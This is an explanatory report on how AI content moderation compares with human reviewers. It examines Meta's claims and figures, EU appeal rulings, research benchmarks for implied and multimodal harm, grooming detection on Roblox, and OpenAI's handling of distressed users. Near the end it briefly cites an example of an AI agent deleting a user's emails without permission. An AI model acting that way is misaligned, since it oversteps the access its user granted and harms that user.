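Meta has the most data on how AI compares with professional moderators, because it has used both for years. In May 2025 it wrote that language models were "operating beyond that of human performance for select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. That December, as an example, it described a test in which a language model detected accounts impersonating celebrities better than both Meta's older software and its human reviewers.

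More examples came in March 2026, when Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI across its apps and rely less on outside companies for moderation. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that had supplied moderators. Meta claimed that in early tests the new systems:

- found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes
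- caught 5,000 attempts a day to steal people's login details that no review team had caught before
- helped to reduce user reports about impersonation of the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%
- reduced views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%, after a wider test of one system.

The first claim is weaker evidence that AI has overtaken people than it sounds, because software can check every post, while reviewers only see the posts that reach them. A system could find twice as much solicitation by checking ten times as many posts, even if it judged each one worse than a person would. The lower mistake rate makes that explanation less likely, but Meta doesn't say how high the original rate was or whether people and software judged the same posts.

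The 5,000 attempts a day are hard to interpret without knowing the total number of attempts. For comparison, Meta removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, or about 435,000 a day. Ads and login scams aren't the same thing, but 5,000 is a small number on a service of that size. The 7% fall in views is the least dramatic figure on the list, but it is more informative because it covers what people saw, including scams that the software missed.

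All four claims concern scams, impersonation or solicitation, where software can often use facts a reviewer wouldn't notice or have time to look up. In one of Meta's examples, a system detected a stolen account from a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which looks harmless by itself. Meta's March announcements contain no comparable figures for hate speech, bullying or threats, where the decision usually depends on what somebody meant.

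### Thirteen per cent fewer mistakes

Meta's broadest claim is still that its systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations. The Decoder had reported this by June 2026. According to Harrison Dupré, Meta repeated both percentages to the Guardian in November and attributed them to its "latest tests". Those may have been the same tests, or new ones that gave the same results.

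Suppose human reviewers see 1,000 violating posts among far more harmless ones. They catch 800 of the violations and remove 100 harmless posts. An AI system that finds 10% more violations would catch 880. The number of harmless posts it would remove depends on what Meta counts as a mistake.

| | Violations caught | Violations missed | Harmless posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 800 | 200 | 100 |
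| AI, if only wrong removals count as mistakes | 880 | 120 | 87 |
| AI, if missed violations count too | 880 | 120 | 141 |

In the last row, the AI makes 261 mistakes in total, 13% fewer than the reviewers' 300, but it removes 41% more harmless posts than they do. Meta's statement refers to mistakes "when enforcing against violating content", which sounds more like the middle row, but the wording is too loose to rule out the last one.

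An average can also combine very different results for different kinds of content. Suppose the reviewers wrongly remove 100 posts, of which 90 were mistaken for scams and 10 were political. If the AI wrongly removes 72 posts as scams and 15 political posts, it makes 87 mistakes, which is 13% fewer overall but 50% more on political posts. The same could happen with languages if the AI improved on English and got worse at Amharic.

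Meta's new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages. Covering a language means only that the system can process it, so a model can return a decision on every Amharic post and still get many wrong.

The percentages also give every mistake the same weight. Taking down a joke for a day counts as one mistake, and so does leaving up a death threat. The tests don't cover decisions about accounts, but if they did, permanently removing an account that somebody's business depends on would also count as one mistake.

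Meta describes a sensible general procedure. Before an AI system makes real decisions, the company compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and it switches to AI only where the AI consistently does better than its current methods. If the experienced reviewers supply the correct answers, ordinary reviewers and the AI can both be tested against them, which is close to the ideal comparison. But the test would still be unfair if the experts saw one side's answers first, or if the AI had learned from the same experts' past decisions and copied their mistakes.

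Outsiders can't check Meta's claims. Days after the March announcement, the Oversight Board's co-chairs asked Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. Their statement, *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), welcomed the possible benefits but said that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. Meta had just claimed that its systems could handle code words, slang and the meanings of emojis. Eight months later, Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) found no independent verification of the 13% figure and no explanation of how Meta ran the tests behind it, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included.

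### Precision on Facebook and Instagram

Meta's precision figures are more useful, because they come from real removals and the company has published them more than once.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | more than 90% | more than 87% |
| End of the first half of 2026 | about 91% | about 92% |

If "more than 87%" means just over 87%, the share of Instagram removals that were wrong fell from nearly 13% to about 8% in under a year, which is a big improvement. Facebook's share barely changed. Meta says the mistake rate was steady in the last quarter of 2025, between the two measurements, except that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what it calls a very brief period. Meta doesn't say which system had the bug. A software fault can double the number of errors worldwide in an afternoon, which is more than one tired moderator could do.

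A platform can raise precision without better judgement by setting a higher threshold for removal, but it will then miss more violations. Meta has openly moved in this direction, and its report for the third quarter of 2025 linked its reduction in mistakes to changes that allowed more speech and to "more targeted deployment of automated systems". The later gain on Instagram could come from better AI, from more cautious removal or from both. The figures also mix decisions by people and software, so they can't show which is more accurate.

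A small error rate still affects a lot of people. Meta reports removing less than 0.1% of content by mistake, but if users post 200 billion pieces of content in a quarter, that could mean up to 200 million wrong removals.

Precision doesn't measure how much violating content stays up. The closest figure Meta publishes for that is prevalence, the share of all views that are of violating content. Meta says the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026 because it used language models to close gaps in enforcement. This is Meta's best published evidence that the new models find content its older methods missed. Precision stayed at about 91%, so the company doesn't seem to have achieved the drop by removing content indiscriminately. However, Meta gives only an average precision for all its policies,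 so precision for nudity alone could have fallen.

The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% on Facebook and from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15% on Instagram. Meta attributes both rises to world events. This is plausible, since wars produce a lot of graphic video, but Meta credits its own AI when prevalence improves. The rise on Facebook also cancelled out a fall in the previous report, which Meta had attributed to adjustments in its detection technology.

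Between the end-of-2025 and mid-2026 nudity figures, Meta switched to measuring prevalence partly with AI, so some of the fall may come from the new way of measuring.

For example, 105 of every 100,000 views might be of adult nudity, including 30 of a style of image that the moderation model doesn't recognise. If the measuring model doesn't recognise it either, it will count only 75. Measured prevalence would fall from 0.105% to 0.075%, almost exactly the fall that Meta reported, while users saw as much nudity as before. There is no evidence that this happened. Meta could rule it out by having people label one quarter's sample as well and publishing both results.

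### Employees' accounts and outside counts

On November 25, 2026, the Guardian published interviews with several anonymous Meta employees who described the change to AI moderation as a mess. They said the systems often misunderstand context, especially in languages other than English, and remove posts that should stay up. Because software works much faster than people, each fault affects more users. According to Harrison Dupré, one employee told the newspaper that even people who know somebody at Meta struggle to get help with a complicated case.

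Accounts of the interviews disagree about how far Meta has cut its moderation teams. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams have two-thirds or half of their former staff. Infobae and *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) report that some have only a third.

These employees know the system from the inside. In June, another insider had already said that the models were removing or hiding harmless posts and that Meta wasn't supervising the fast rollout closely enough, according to The Decoder. But people who handle complaints mostly see cases that went wrong, and some may fear for their jobs. They can describe the kinds of mistakes the AI makes, but probably don't know whether it makes more of them than the reviewers it replaced.

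Their account and Meta's 13% figure could both be true. An AI that is better at judging scams and worse at judging political content could do well on average and still anger many activists. Meta didn't address this possibility in its reply to the Guardian. It said that everyone is subject to the same rules, that claims of enforcement based on political affiliation or advocacy are baseless, and that users can appeal.

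Activists have tried to count moderation mistakes. Repro Uncensored, an organisation that tracks online censorship, recorded 81 account removals and severe restrictions affecting reproductive health and queer groups in 2024 and 210 in 2025, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It recorded 657 in the first half of 2026. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* attributes all 657 to Meta, but Infobae, citing a description of the group's report, puts 514 of them on Meta's platforms, in a count covering 44 countries.

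The lower figure is safer to use. It works out to about 86 incidents a month in 2026, nearly five times the monthly figure of about 18 in 2025. This doesn't show that Meta's error rate rose fivefold, because Repro Uncensored can only record the cases it hears about, and it probably hears about more as it becomes better known. The 2025 figure also dates from before the end of the year and covers particular kinds of groups, while the 2026 count may be broader. And as Infobae points out, a recorded incident doesn't prove that the decision was wrong or that AI made it.

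Repro Uncensored is also suing Meta with other groups, so it isn't a neutral observer. The coalition wants Meta, among other things, to reveal whether a person or a machine made each decision, according to GCN's *Digital rights groups and queer organisations take legal action against Meta*. Without that information, nobody outside Meta can tell how often the AI is to blame.

Complaints like these predate the new AI. The Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh and a researcher at Utrecht University examined 3,520 cases that users submitted between 2021 and 2025, before the March 2026 rollout. Hamit (2026) writes in *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* that only 32.5% of these cases involved an identifiable policy violation, and that Meta didn't respond to nearly half of the 2,828 appeals that 7amleh filed. The older combination of human reviewers and software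 evidently had trouble with political content in Arabic too, so human moderators would not necessarily have avoided every mistake made in 2026.

### Disputes in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act also lets users challenge a platform's decision before an independent dispute body. The rulings aren't binding, but platforms must engage with the bodies in good faith. One of these bodies publishes figures for several platforms, so its results don't depend on the companies' own reporting.

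Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. The Centre's staff look at the disputed content and decide whether the platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account. They reviewed content in nearly 3,000 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. The staff disagreed with 52% of decisions to remove content and 63% of decisions to leave it up.

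Facebook removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude even though both nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The Appeals Centre recommended restoring it for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026. MyJoyOnline's *Meta repeatedly snubs EU body over Facebook and Instagram user bans* describes a case in which Instagram instead left up comments comparing Black footballers to monkeys after a Champions League match. Neither case seems to depend on a subtle reading of the rules.

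The 52% is compatible with Meta's claim of 91% precision, because people rarely dispute a removal that they know they deserved. At 91% precision, 900 of every 10,000 removals are wrong and 9,100 are right. If users dispute 10% of the wrong removals and 1% of the right ones, the Appeals Centre will receive 90 good complaints and 91 bad ones. It will disagree with the platform in about half of these disputes, even though the platform was right in 91% of its removals.

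The results by platform are as follows. The second column covers only disputes about hate speech.

| | Disagreed with a removal | Disagreed with leaving up reported hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 55% | 61% |
| Instagram | 47% | 74% |
| TikTok | 49% | 83% |
| YouTube | n/a | 58% |

The TikTok figure is a share of disputes, so it can't be used to estimate TikTok's recall. MyJoyOnline wrongly describes it as the share of potential hate speech that the platform didn't take down. The comparison between platforms is also unreliable, because organisations as well as individuals can submit disputes, and one experienced campaign group that brings only strong cases against TikTok could raise the platform's figure a lot.

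The Appeals Centre decided more than 1,400 hate speech disputes and disagreed with the platform in 70%, finding that platforms had wrongly left up about 1,000 posts that users had reported. Precision figures leave out these posts, and so does any test that uses only removed content. But the results don't show whether software or a person made the original decision, so they can't show which does better.

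Platforms failed to supply the content to the Appeals Centre in 72% of more than 10,000 decisions, and the Centre then ruled for the user by default. Those rulings don't show who was right. If platforms supply content more quickly when they expect to win, the 59% figure is too low. If they can locate old posts more easily in simple cases, it could be too high or too low.

The gap in evidence is widest for suspended accounts. Appeals Centre Europe could review fewer than 150 suspensions across all platforms and disagreed with about 35% of them. Meta provided the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases, according to MyJoyOnline. Meta says people make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts, but in nearly all of these cases the Appeals Centre could not check whether the decision was right.

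## Can a classifier recognise subtle harm?

A classifier's overall accuracy doesn't show how well it recognises subtle harm, which people convey through implication, context or accumulation rather than openly offensive words or images. "Hope you've got good locks" hints at a break-in. Stereotypes, sarcasm and coded references also rely on the reader to supply what the author left out. For example, "A family from over the border has moved in next door, time to count the bicycles" implies that foreigners steal.

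Harm can also come from combining a picture with text. A photo of a councillor's front door and the words "She loves visitors" are harmless separately, but a post that combines them shows angry strangers where to find her.

Some harm builds up over many messages. In an online game, an adult might ask a child her age on Monday, her school on Thursday and, the following week, whether she uses another chat app. Any one of these questions could come from another child.

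A classifier can recognise the hint about locks only if it has learned what people tend to mean by such remarks. For the photo, it has to analyse the picture and the caption together, and for the questions, it needs the earlier messages as input.

### Polite threats and quoted insults

A classifier that relies heavily on offensive words misses hostile comments written in polite language and flags harmless comments that contain an insult.

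Many harmless comments contain an insult because the author is mentioning the word rather than using it. A man who shouts a slur at his neighbour is using it, but she only mentions it when she quotes him in a post asking for witnesses. A classifier that deletes her post silences the victim. People also quote slurs to condemn them. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that software that confuses use with mention removes posts that argue against hatred, and that teaching a model the distinction reduces these errors.

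Reclaimed slurs are harder, because the author really does use the word. A gay man may greet a friend with a word that would be an insult from a stranger. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* treats the author's membership of the group as essential context, but the text often gives no sign of it, so the researchers told annotators to assume that the author belonged. People who agree on what a post means can still disagree about whether software should flag it. The researchers asked separately whether the annotators would want a moderation model to report the text as hate speech.

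In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, to detect toxic comments. They used 20,000 news-site comments from the public Civil Comments dataset for training and 4,000 more for testing. The classifier was 94% accurate, but approving every comment would have been 92% accurate. It missed 120 of the 316 toxic comments and wrongly flagged 118 harmless ones.

Dhara and Sheth then estimated how much each word had contributed to a comment's score. In the wrongly flagged comments they examined, one word tended to dominate the score. In the missed ones, the insult was indirect, so the contributions were weak and spread out. They chose a few comments as examples, so their analysis shows how such mistakes can happen but not how often each cause applies.

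One of the wrongly flagged comments is a sarcastic remark that "Lady" Hillary enjoys looking down on "us poor, deplorable masses". Its reference label is "not toxic", though many readers would call it an insult. When the harm is subtle, some of the errors counted against a classifier may be errors in the labels.

### Early tests of implied hate

Researchers began publishing tests for these mistakes around 2021. HateCheck, by Röttger and colleagues, is a set of short invented posts grouped by the ability they test, such as telling an attack from a post that quotes a slur to condemn it. For *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief and colleagues collected tweets that express hate indirectly and had annotators write out what the tweets implied. ToxiGen, published by Hartvigsen and colleagues in 2022, contains more than 250,000 statements about minority groups, written by a language model and mostly free of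 slurs and swearing.

A high score on ToxiGen is weaker evidence than it looks, because SafePhi and the models compared with it did much better on GPT-written hate speech than on human-labelled data. Newer models may also have seen these public datasets during training, which would raise their scores.

*GuardEval*, by Machlovi and colleagues, is a newer test that combines several public datasets and has 106 categories, including implied offence and subtle racial and gender bias. On users' messages to chatbots, OpenAI's moderation model had an average F1 of 0.64 and Llama Guard had 0.61. A model the researchers trained on GuardEval's own data reached 0.83. As with SafePhi, some of that lead may come from learning the datasets' labelling patterns. The averages also include open insults and threats, so they don't show how well any of the three models handled implied harm.

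### Offensive words, harmful intent and instructions

A better test would separate how offensive a text looks from what its author wants. Zhang, Peng and Loftin did this in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (September 2026) by asking language models to apply three rules one at a time.

The surface rule forbids sensitive expressions that are explicit, repeated, severe or central to the text, but allows mild or passing ones. The intent rule forbids texts whose author personally endorses or encourages harmful behaviour. The instructions rule forbids practical guidance for causing harm, but allows requests for it. "I want to hurt him" therefore breaks the intent rule but not the instructions rule.

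The texts came from four existing collections, including 20,000 comments from Civil Comments and the dataset that OpenAI released with its 2022 classifier. These collections have no separate labels for the three rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that wasn't one of the four they tested, score every text from 0 to 10 on six features without seeing the rules. Fixed formulas turned the scores into reference labels. A text broke the intent rule if

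*T* > 3, *S* > 3 and *S* − *D* > 2,

where *T* is how far the text deals with a harmful subject, *S* is how strongly the author supports what it describes, and *D* is how far the author criticises it or reports it neutrally. A news report of a stabbing might get 9, 0 and 9, which makes it safe. "I hope he gets beaten up" might get 7, 9 and 0, which makes it unsafe.

The table shows each model's recall on two of the collections.

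| | Civil Comments: surface | Civil Comments: intent | OpenAI dataset: surface | OpenAI dataset: intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

On Civil Comments, all four models were much better at finding offensive wording than harmful intent. The gap was widest for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which found 91% of the comments that broke the surface rule and 25% of those that broke the intent rule. But on OpenAI's dataset, Gemini found 80% of the intent violations, so it can recognise harmful intent in some texts. Zhang and colleagues point out that threats in existing datasets often use explicit, standard wording, which would make them easier to find.

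Gemini's accuracy on Civil Comments gives the opposite impression, at 92% for intent and 57% for surface expression. These figures imply that at most about 11% of the comments violated the intent rule, so a program that approved everything would have scored at least 89% on intent. Surface accuracy was low mainly because the models flagged a lot of mild language. Across the collections, the harmless texts that at least one model flagged under the surface rule include "Life is a bitch but every dog has its day" and a complaint that a Fast and Furious film was "a load of shite".

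### Asking about the same text twice

A model can do fairly well on each rule without applying any of them. If it labels every text by how dangerous it sounds, it will be right whenever the rule gives the same label.

To detect whether a model ignores the rule it is given, Zhang and colleagues compared each model's answers to the same text under two rules. They looked separately at texts that broke only one of the two rules, and counted a model as correct only if it got both answers right. A model that ignores the rule gives the same answer twice, so it scores zero on these texts. Tossing a coin for each answer would score 25%.

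The models performed worst on the intent and instructions rules. When a text broke only one of these rules, they judged both correctly 25% to 31% of the time on Civil Comments and 6% to 17% of the time on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For example, Llama labelled the question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" as unsafe under both rules. The question suggests harmful intent but contains no instructions.

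Gemini and Llama had similar scores on the Civil Comments pairs, but apparently for different reasons. Most of the Civil Comments texts that broke only one of these rules were probably hostile comments without instructions. Gemini found 25% of the intent violations and got 25% of the pairs right, so its main problem there was missing the hostility. Llama found 62% of the intent violations but got only 28% of the pairs right, which suggests that it often flagged the same comments for containing instructions. A service that used Gemini would leave many hostile comments up, while one that used Llama would more often mistake angry remarks for instructions.

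### Can the reference labels be trusted?

The study's weak point is that it treats another model's scores as the correct answers. Some of the comments the models "missed" show why this matters. One claims that activists and socialists control the schools. Another says that too many Somali immigrants commit violent crimes and asks why Canada would want more of them. A third blames multiculturalism for making the country unsafe.

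All three comments are hostile to a group of people. But the rule given to the models is based on whether the author endorses or encourages "real-world sensitive behaviours", and a moderator who took that literally might leave all three up. The formula uses a broader test, based on whether the author supports whatever the text describes. GPT-4.1 gave the three comments 4, 4 and 5 for support, just above the cut-off of 3. Zhang and colleagues repeated the paired test with stricter cut-offs and got broadly similar results, but these three comments would count as safe under those cut-offs.

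The ToxicChat results are also odd. Gemini's recall for intent was 16% and its accuracy was 55%, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as conservative on this collection. If Gemini rarely flagged harmless chats, these figures imply that the formula labelled roughly half the chats as showing harmful intent, which is hard to believe of ordinary conversations with a chatbot.

Five people with research backgrounds in language technology checked a sample of 200 texts without seeing the scores or the formula's labels. Their majority judgement matched the formula's label on 82% of texts for surface expression, 84% for intent and 98% for instructions. These percentages leave out texts where the annotators had no clear majority or the majority was unsure. The sample deliberately includes many difficult texts, so the formula's labels may be more accurate across the full collections.

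Even a low error rate in the labels can distort measured recall when violations are rare. Suppose 600 of 10,000 comments express harmful intent. The formula labels all 600 correctly but also mislabels 4% of the other 9,400, which adds 376 comments. A model that judged every comment correctly would appear to have found only 600 of 976 violations, a recall of 61%.

The original human labels for Civil Comments give some support to the result. Gemini found 88% of the comments labelled as insults but only 44% of those labelled as attacks on somebody's identity, which commenters can phrase as opinions about crime or immigration. GPT-5.2's figures were almost the same, at 90% and 45%. Qwen, the smallest model, showed the reverse, at 56% and 88%. So Gemini probably misses a lot of indirect hostility, but 25% isn't a reliable estimate of how much it finds.

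### Harm in short videos

A video can imply something by combining speech, pictures, music and on-screen text. Li, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Beyond the Explicit* (November 2026), using 7,110 short videos they collected from six services, including Instagram, Telegram and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.

Of these videos, 566 belong to a category for content that makes harmful attitudes seem normal. In one example, the text, sound and pictures together present pregnancy as a reason to avoid responsibility, making it look acceptable to abandon a partner. Three people labelled each video, and a vote within the ten-person team settled disputes. On a sample of 1,600 videos, agreement (kappa) was 0.79 for this category, almost as high as the 0.82 for all categories together.

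Four openly available models did badly at recognising harmful attitudes, with F1 scores between 0.18 and 0.26. One of them, InternVL3.5, scored 0.18 on harmful attitudes but 0.79 on violence, pornography and terror.

Li and colleagues built a system, DeepHarm-VL, on another of the four models, Qwen3-VL. It gives the model 60 frames from the video, a transcript, and written descriptions of the speaker's emotion and the background sounds. The model first picks a likely category, then checks the video against detailed rules and examples for that category. The system raised F1 for harmful attitudes from 0.25 to 0.55. F1 was 0.49 without the descriptions of emotion and sound, and 0.50 without the two-step procedure.

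The test set had 2,139 videos, of which 172 promoted harmful attitudes. Qwen3-VL by itself found 27 of them and wrongly put 16 other videos in the category. DeepHarm-VL found 73 and wrongly included 19. These counts give a kappa between the model's labels and the reference labels of 0.23 for Qwen3-VL and 0.53 for DeepHarm-VL. Both are well below the 0.79 among the annotators, though the comparison is rough.

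The annotators had advantages, however. They had helped to define the categories, chosen the videos and practised together over three rounds. They could watch the whole video, while the models got still frames and a transcript of the audio. New moderators with only the written rules would probably agree less, especially since people disagree about which values are harmful. The definitions draw partly on Chinese regulations and platform rules, so moderators elsewhere might reject some of them. All the models were small enough to run on four graphics cards, so the results don't show what the strongest commercial models can do.

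Classifiers have similar problems with still images. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos found in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) that tools for moderating AI-generated images were usually right when they flagged an image but missed many harmful ones. The tools couldn't reliably flag images that promoted stereotypes or hatred.

### A pattern across many messages

Grooming means building a child's trust in order to exploit them. Much of it consists of friendly messages and ordinary questions, so a filter that scores each message separately has little evidence of harm to detect. If it gives twenty such messages a score of 0.1 each and blocks anything above 0.5, all twenty get through. Lowering the threshold enough to block them would also block a lot of normal chat between children.

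*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) found that the chat filter on Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, caught isolated explicit terms but often missed harm that emerged over a conversation, including grooming. The researchers recorded video of the public chat in four games during 2024 and 2025, and used software to read about two million messages from the screen. Roblox had masked part of 88,273 of them, about 4%.

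To find these cases, the researchers grouped the messages into blocks of 50 and labelled 2,000 blocks by hand to choose the best of four language models. That model then flagged 7,254 of the 38,856 blocks (19%) as unsafe. The share that the filter missed could be higher or lower, because the researchers checked only samples of the flagged blocks and the model may have overlooked others. They saw only what appeared on the screen, so they couldn't tell whether Roblox later investigated any of the accounts.

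Roblox (2025) describes its separate system, Sentinel, which looks for patterns over time on a service that averages 6.1 billion chat messages a day. Sentinel turns each message into an embedding and compares it with two collections of past chat. One collection comes from users with long, clean records. The other contains 13,000 examples from conversations in which moderators found clear evidence of child endangerment.

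Sentinel gives a message a higher risk score if it is closer to the harmful examples, and ignores messages that don't clearly resemble either the harmful or the ordinary ones. In Roblox's example, "Hey, how are you?" matches the ordinary chat and "Where are you from?" matches the harmful conversations. One such question isn't enough for a flag, but Sentinel may then gather more information about what follows.

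Sentinel then examines how a user's scores are distributed. Taking the average could hide a few worrying messages among many friendly ones, so it measures skewness, which is high when a few unusually high scores stand out from the rest. The standard formula is

skewness = average of ((*x* − *m*) ÷ *s*)³,

where *x* is a message's score, *m* is the mean of the scores and *s* is their standard deviation. Cubing gives extra weight to scores far from the mean and preserves whether they are above or below it.

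Suppose two users each send 100 messages. Half of Anna's messages score 0.1 and the other half score 0.3. Ben sends 95 messages that score 0.16 and five that score 0.96. Both users average 0.2, but Anna's skewness is 0 and Ben's is about 4.1. If Ben sent twice as many messages in the same proportions, his skewness would stay the same, so sending more messages doesn't in itself raise a user's skewness.

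Skewness alone could miss a user whose messages were nearly all alarming, because none of them would stand out. Sentinel therefore also flags users whose messages strongly match the harmful examples overall. Trained analysts, typically former CIA or FBI agents and other experts, investigate the flagged cases, and Roblox uses their decisions to update the examples.

In the first half of 2025, Sentinel helped Roblox submit about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Roblox attributes 35% of the cases it detected in that period to Sentinel. These figures suggest that Sentinel finds cases worth investigating, but they don't include how many flags the analysts dismissed or how many groomers the system missed.

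The second version of Sentinel includes a tool that lets other services test it on their own labelled conversations, according to ROOST, an organisation that supports open-source safety software. ROOST also distributes a Roblox classifier that detects requests for personal information as well as the information itself. For example, a safety team would want to know that a stranger had asked "What school do you go to", even though the question contains no personal data.

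Another approach is to score both individual messages and the whole conversation. The Technology Coalition's *New Technology to Help Companies Keep Young People Safe* gives an example from a classifier by Thorn, a child-safety organisation. The classifier gives the conversation a grooming risk of 90%, although the opening message scores only 19.3% for a reference to age and some other messages get no label.

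Good training data for detecting grooming is scarce. According to *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (2025), most research has tried to detect grooming only after the conversation is complete, when it may be too late to protect the child. A label for a whole conversation also doesn't show which message should have triggered a warning. *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* (2025) reports that recent work on prevention has relied mainly on chats from sting operations. Real victims write differently from adults who pose as children, so a classifier that works on sting chats may do worse on chats with real children.

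### Distress and reliance on a chatbot

With chatbots, the user may be the person at risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 clinicians on several such risks, including suicide, psychosis and emotional reliance. OpenAI considers users emotionally reliant if they show signs of exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. A user who writes "I like talking to you" may just be enjoying the conversation. The same message is worrying if the user has stopped seeing friends, which may only become clear over weeks.

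OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened attachment. Signs this rare are hard to detect without many false alarms. In a million messages, the earlier example classifier, with its 90% recall, would correctly flag about 270 and wrongly flag nearly 10,000. OpenAI likewise compares its task to testing for a rare disease.

Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of the models' responses in serious mental health situations. They agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. If half the responses were desirable, that agreement would give a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54, close to the 0.46 for Reddit moderators in an earlier study. However, the clinicians were rating the models' responses, and OpenAI doesn't report how often they agreed on whether a user was at risk. Two psychiatrists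 could agree that a user was becoming dependent and still disagree about whether the model should bring it up.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the model's automated score on emotional reliance rose from 0.507 in August 2025 to 0.976 in October. The test uses deliberately difficult conversations, so this is a large improvement by OpenAI's own definitions. But it doesn't mean that clinicians would approve of 97.6% of the responses, since clinicians often disagree with each other.

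OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced a way to carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. A specially trained model writes short "safety summaries" of earlier signs of serious risk, and OpenAI keeps these summaries for a limited time. ChatGPT can then respond more cautiously to a request that would look harmless by itself. The method covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not emotional reliance.

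OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to recognise risk that emerges within a single long conversation. In internal tests of such conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The safety summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain errors. An error could affect how ChatGPT treats the same person in a later conversation.

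### Would people do better with the same information?

Human moderators often have an advantage with subtle harm because they can look beyond the post. Suppose 100 people write "Hope you've got good locks", 30 of them as a threat and 70 as a joke or friendly advice. A person or program that sees only those words can't tell the comments apart, so the most accurate policy is to leave all 100 up, which is right 70% of the time.

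Now suppose the judge can also see each author's other comments, and that 25 of the 30 people making threats have sent the same person hostile comments before, compared with 5 of the other 70. Removing only the comments from people with that history gives the right decision in 90 of the 100 cases. A moderator who scored 90% with this information would look much better than a classifier that scored 70% without it, even if they were equally good at judging what they saw.

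The five annotators who checked Zhang and colleagues' labels saw only the text, as the models did. Pairs of annotators agreed on intent 71% of the time. This understates their consistency, because it counts "uncertain" versus "safe" as a disagreement. When an annotator chose either safe or unsafe, the choice matched the formula's label 80% of the time on average.

Gemini would probably have scored lower than the annotators. Its results on Civil Comments imply an accuracy of about 62% on a sample in which half the texts broke the intent rule. But the annotators' 200 texts came from all four collections, and on OpenAI's dataset the models found most of the intent violations. The annotators also had longer instructions than the models, with examples such as "They deserved to be harmed." Zhang and colleagues don't give the models' scores on those 200 texts, so a direct comparison isn't possible.

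Some cases are hard for people too, even with extra context. Roblox says that groomers use indirect and coded language that makes patterns hard to detect "even for human reviewers", even though its analysts can investigate a case in depth. A fair test would give moderators and models the same posts twice, first alone and then with the thread and the author's history. This would show how much of the moderators' advantage comes from better judgement and how much from seeing more context.

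## Why does new harmful content get past a filter, and how is the gap found?

A filter can miss new harm even when it is obvious to people, just as it can miss subtle harm that moderators have dealt with for years. Suppose people who dislike the councillor start posting a key emoji under her photos to mean they know where she lives. Within a month, everyone in town understands it. But the service's word list doesn't contain the emoji, and its classifier learned from comments in which a key meant somebody had bought a house.

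This is an example of drift, a change over time in content, language or policy that makes a classifier's training out of date. Drift is a particular problem for topic filters, which cover a fixed list of words, known items or harm categories. Some people deliberately change their words or images to avoid a filter, but filters go out of date even when nobody does this.

### Five kinds of change

The table shows what tends to happen if nobody updates the filter.

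| What changes | Word or fingerprint list | Trained classifier | Language model that reads the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harm has no category | Misses it | Usually misses it | Misses it unless a general rule covers it |
| A new word or symbol appears | Misses it | Misses it unless the surrounding words help | May work it out from context |
| An old word gains a new meaning | Misses it, or flags every use | Tends to apply the old meaning | May work it out from context |
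| A new event or format appears | Misses it until somebody adds it | Often misses it | May lack the facts to understand it |
| The policy changes | Applies the old rule | Applies the old rule | Gets the new text, but may not follow it |

A filter can miss harmful content that is easy to understand because none of its categories cover it. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that deletes a user's emails without permission. A filter for hate speech, violence and cyberattacks may have no category for this. Earlier video collections had focused on openly harmful material, so Li and colleagues added a category for videos that make harmful attitudes seem normal.

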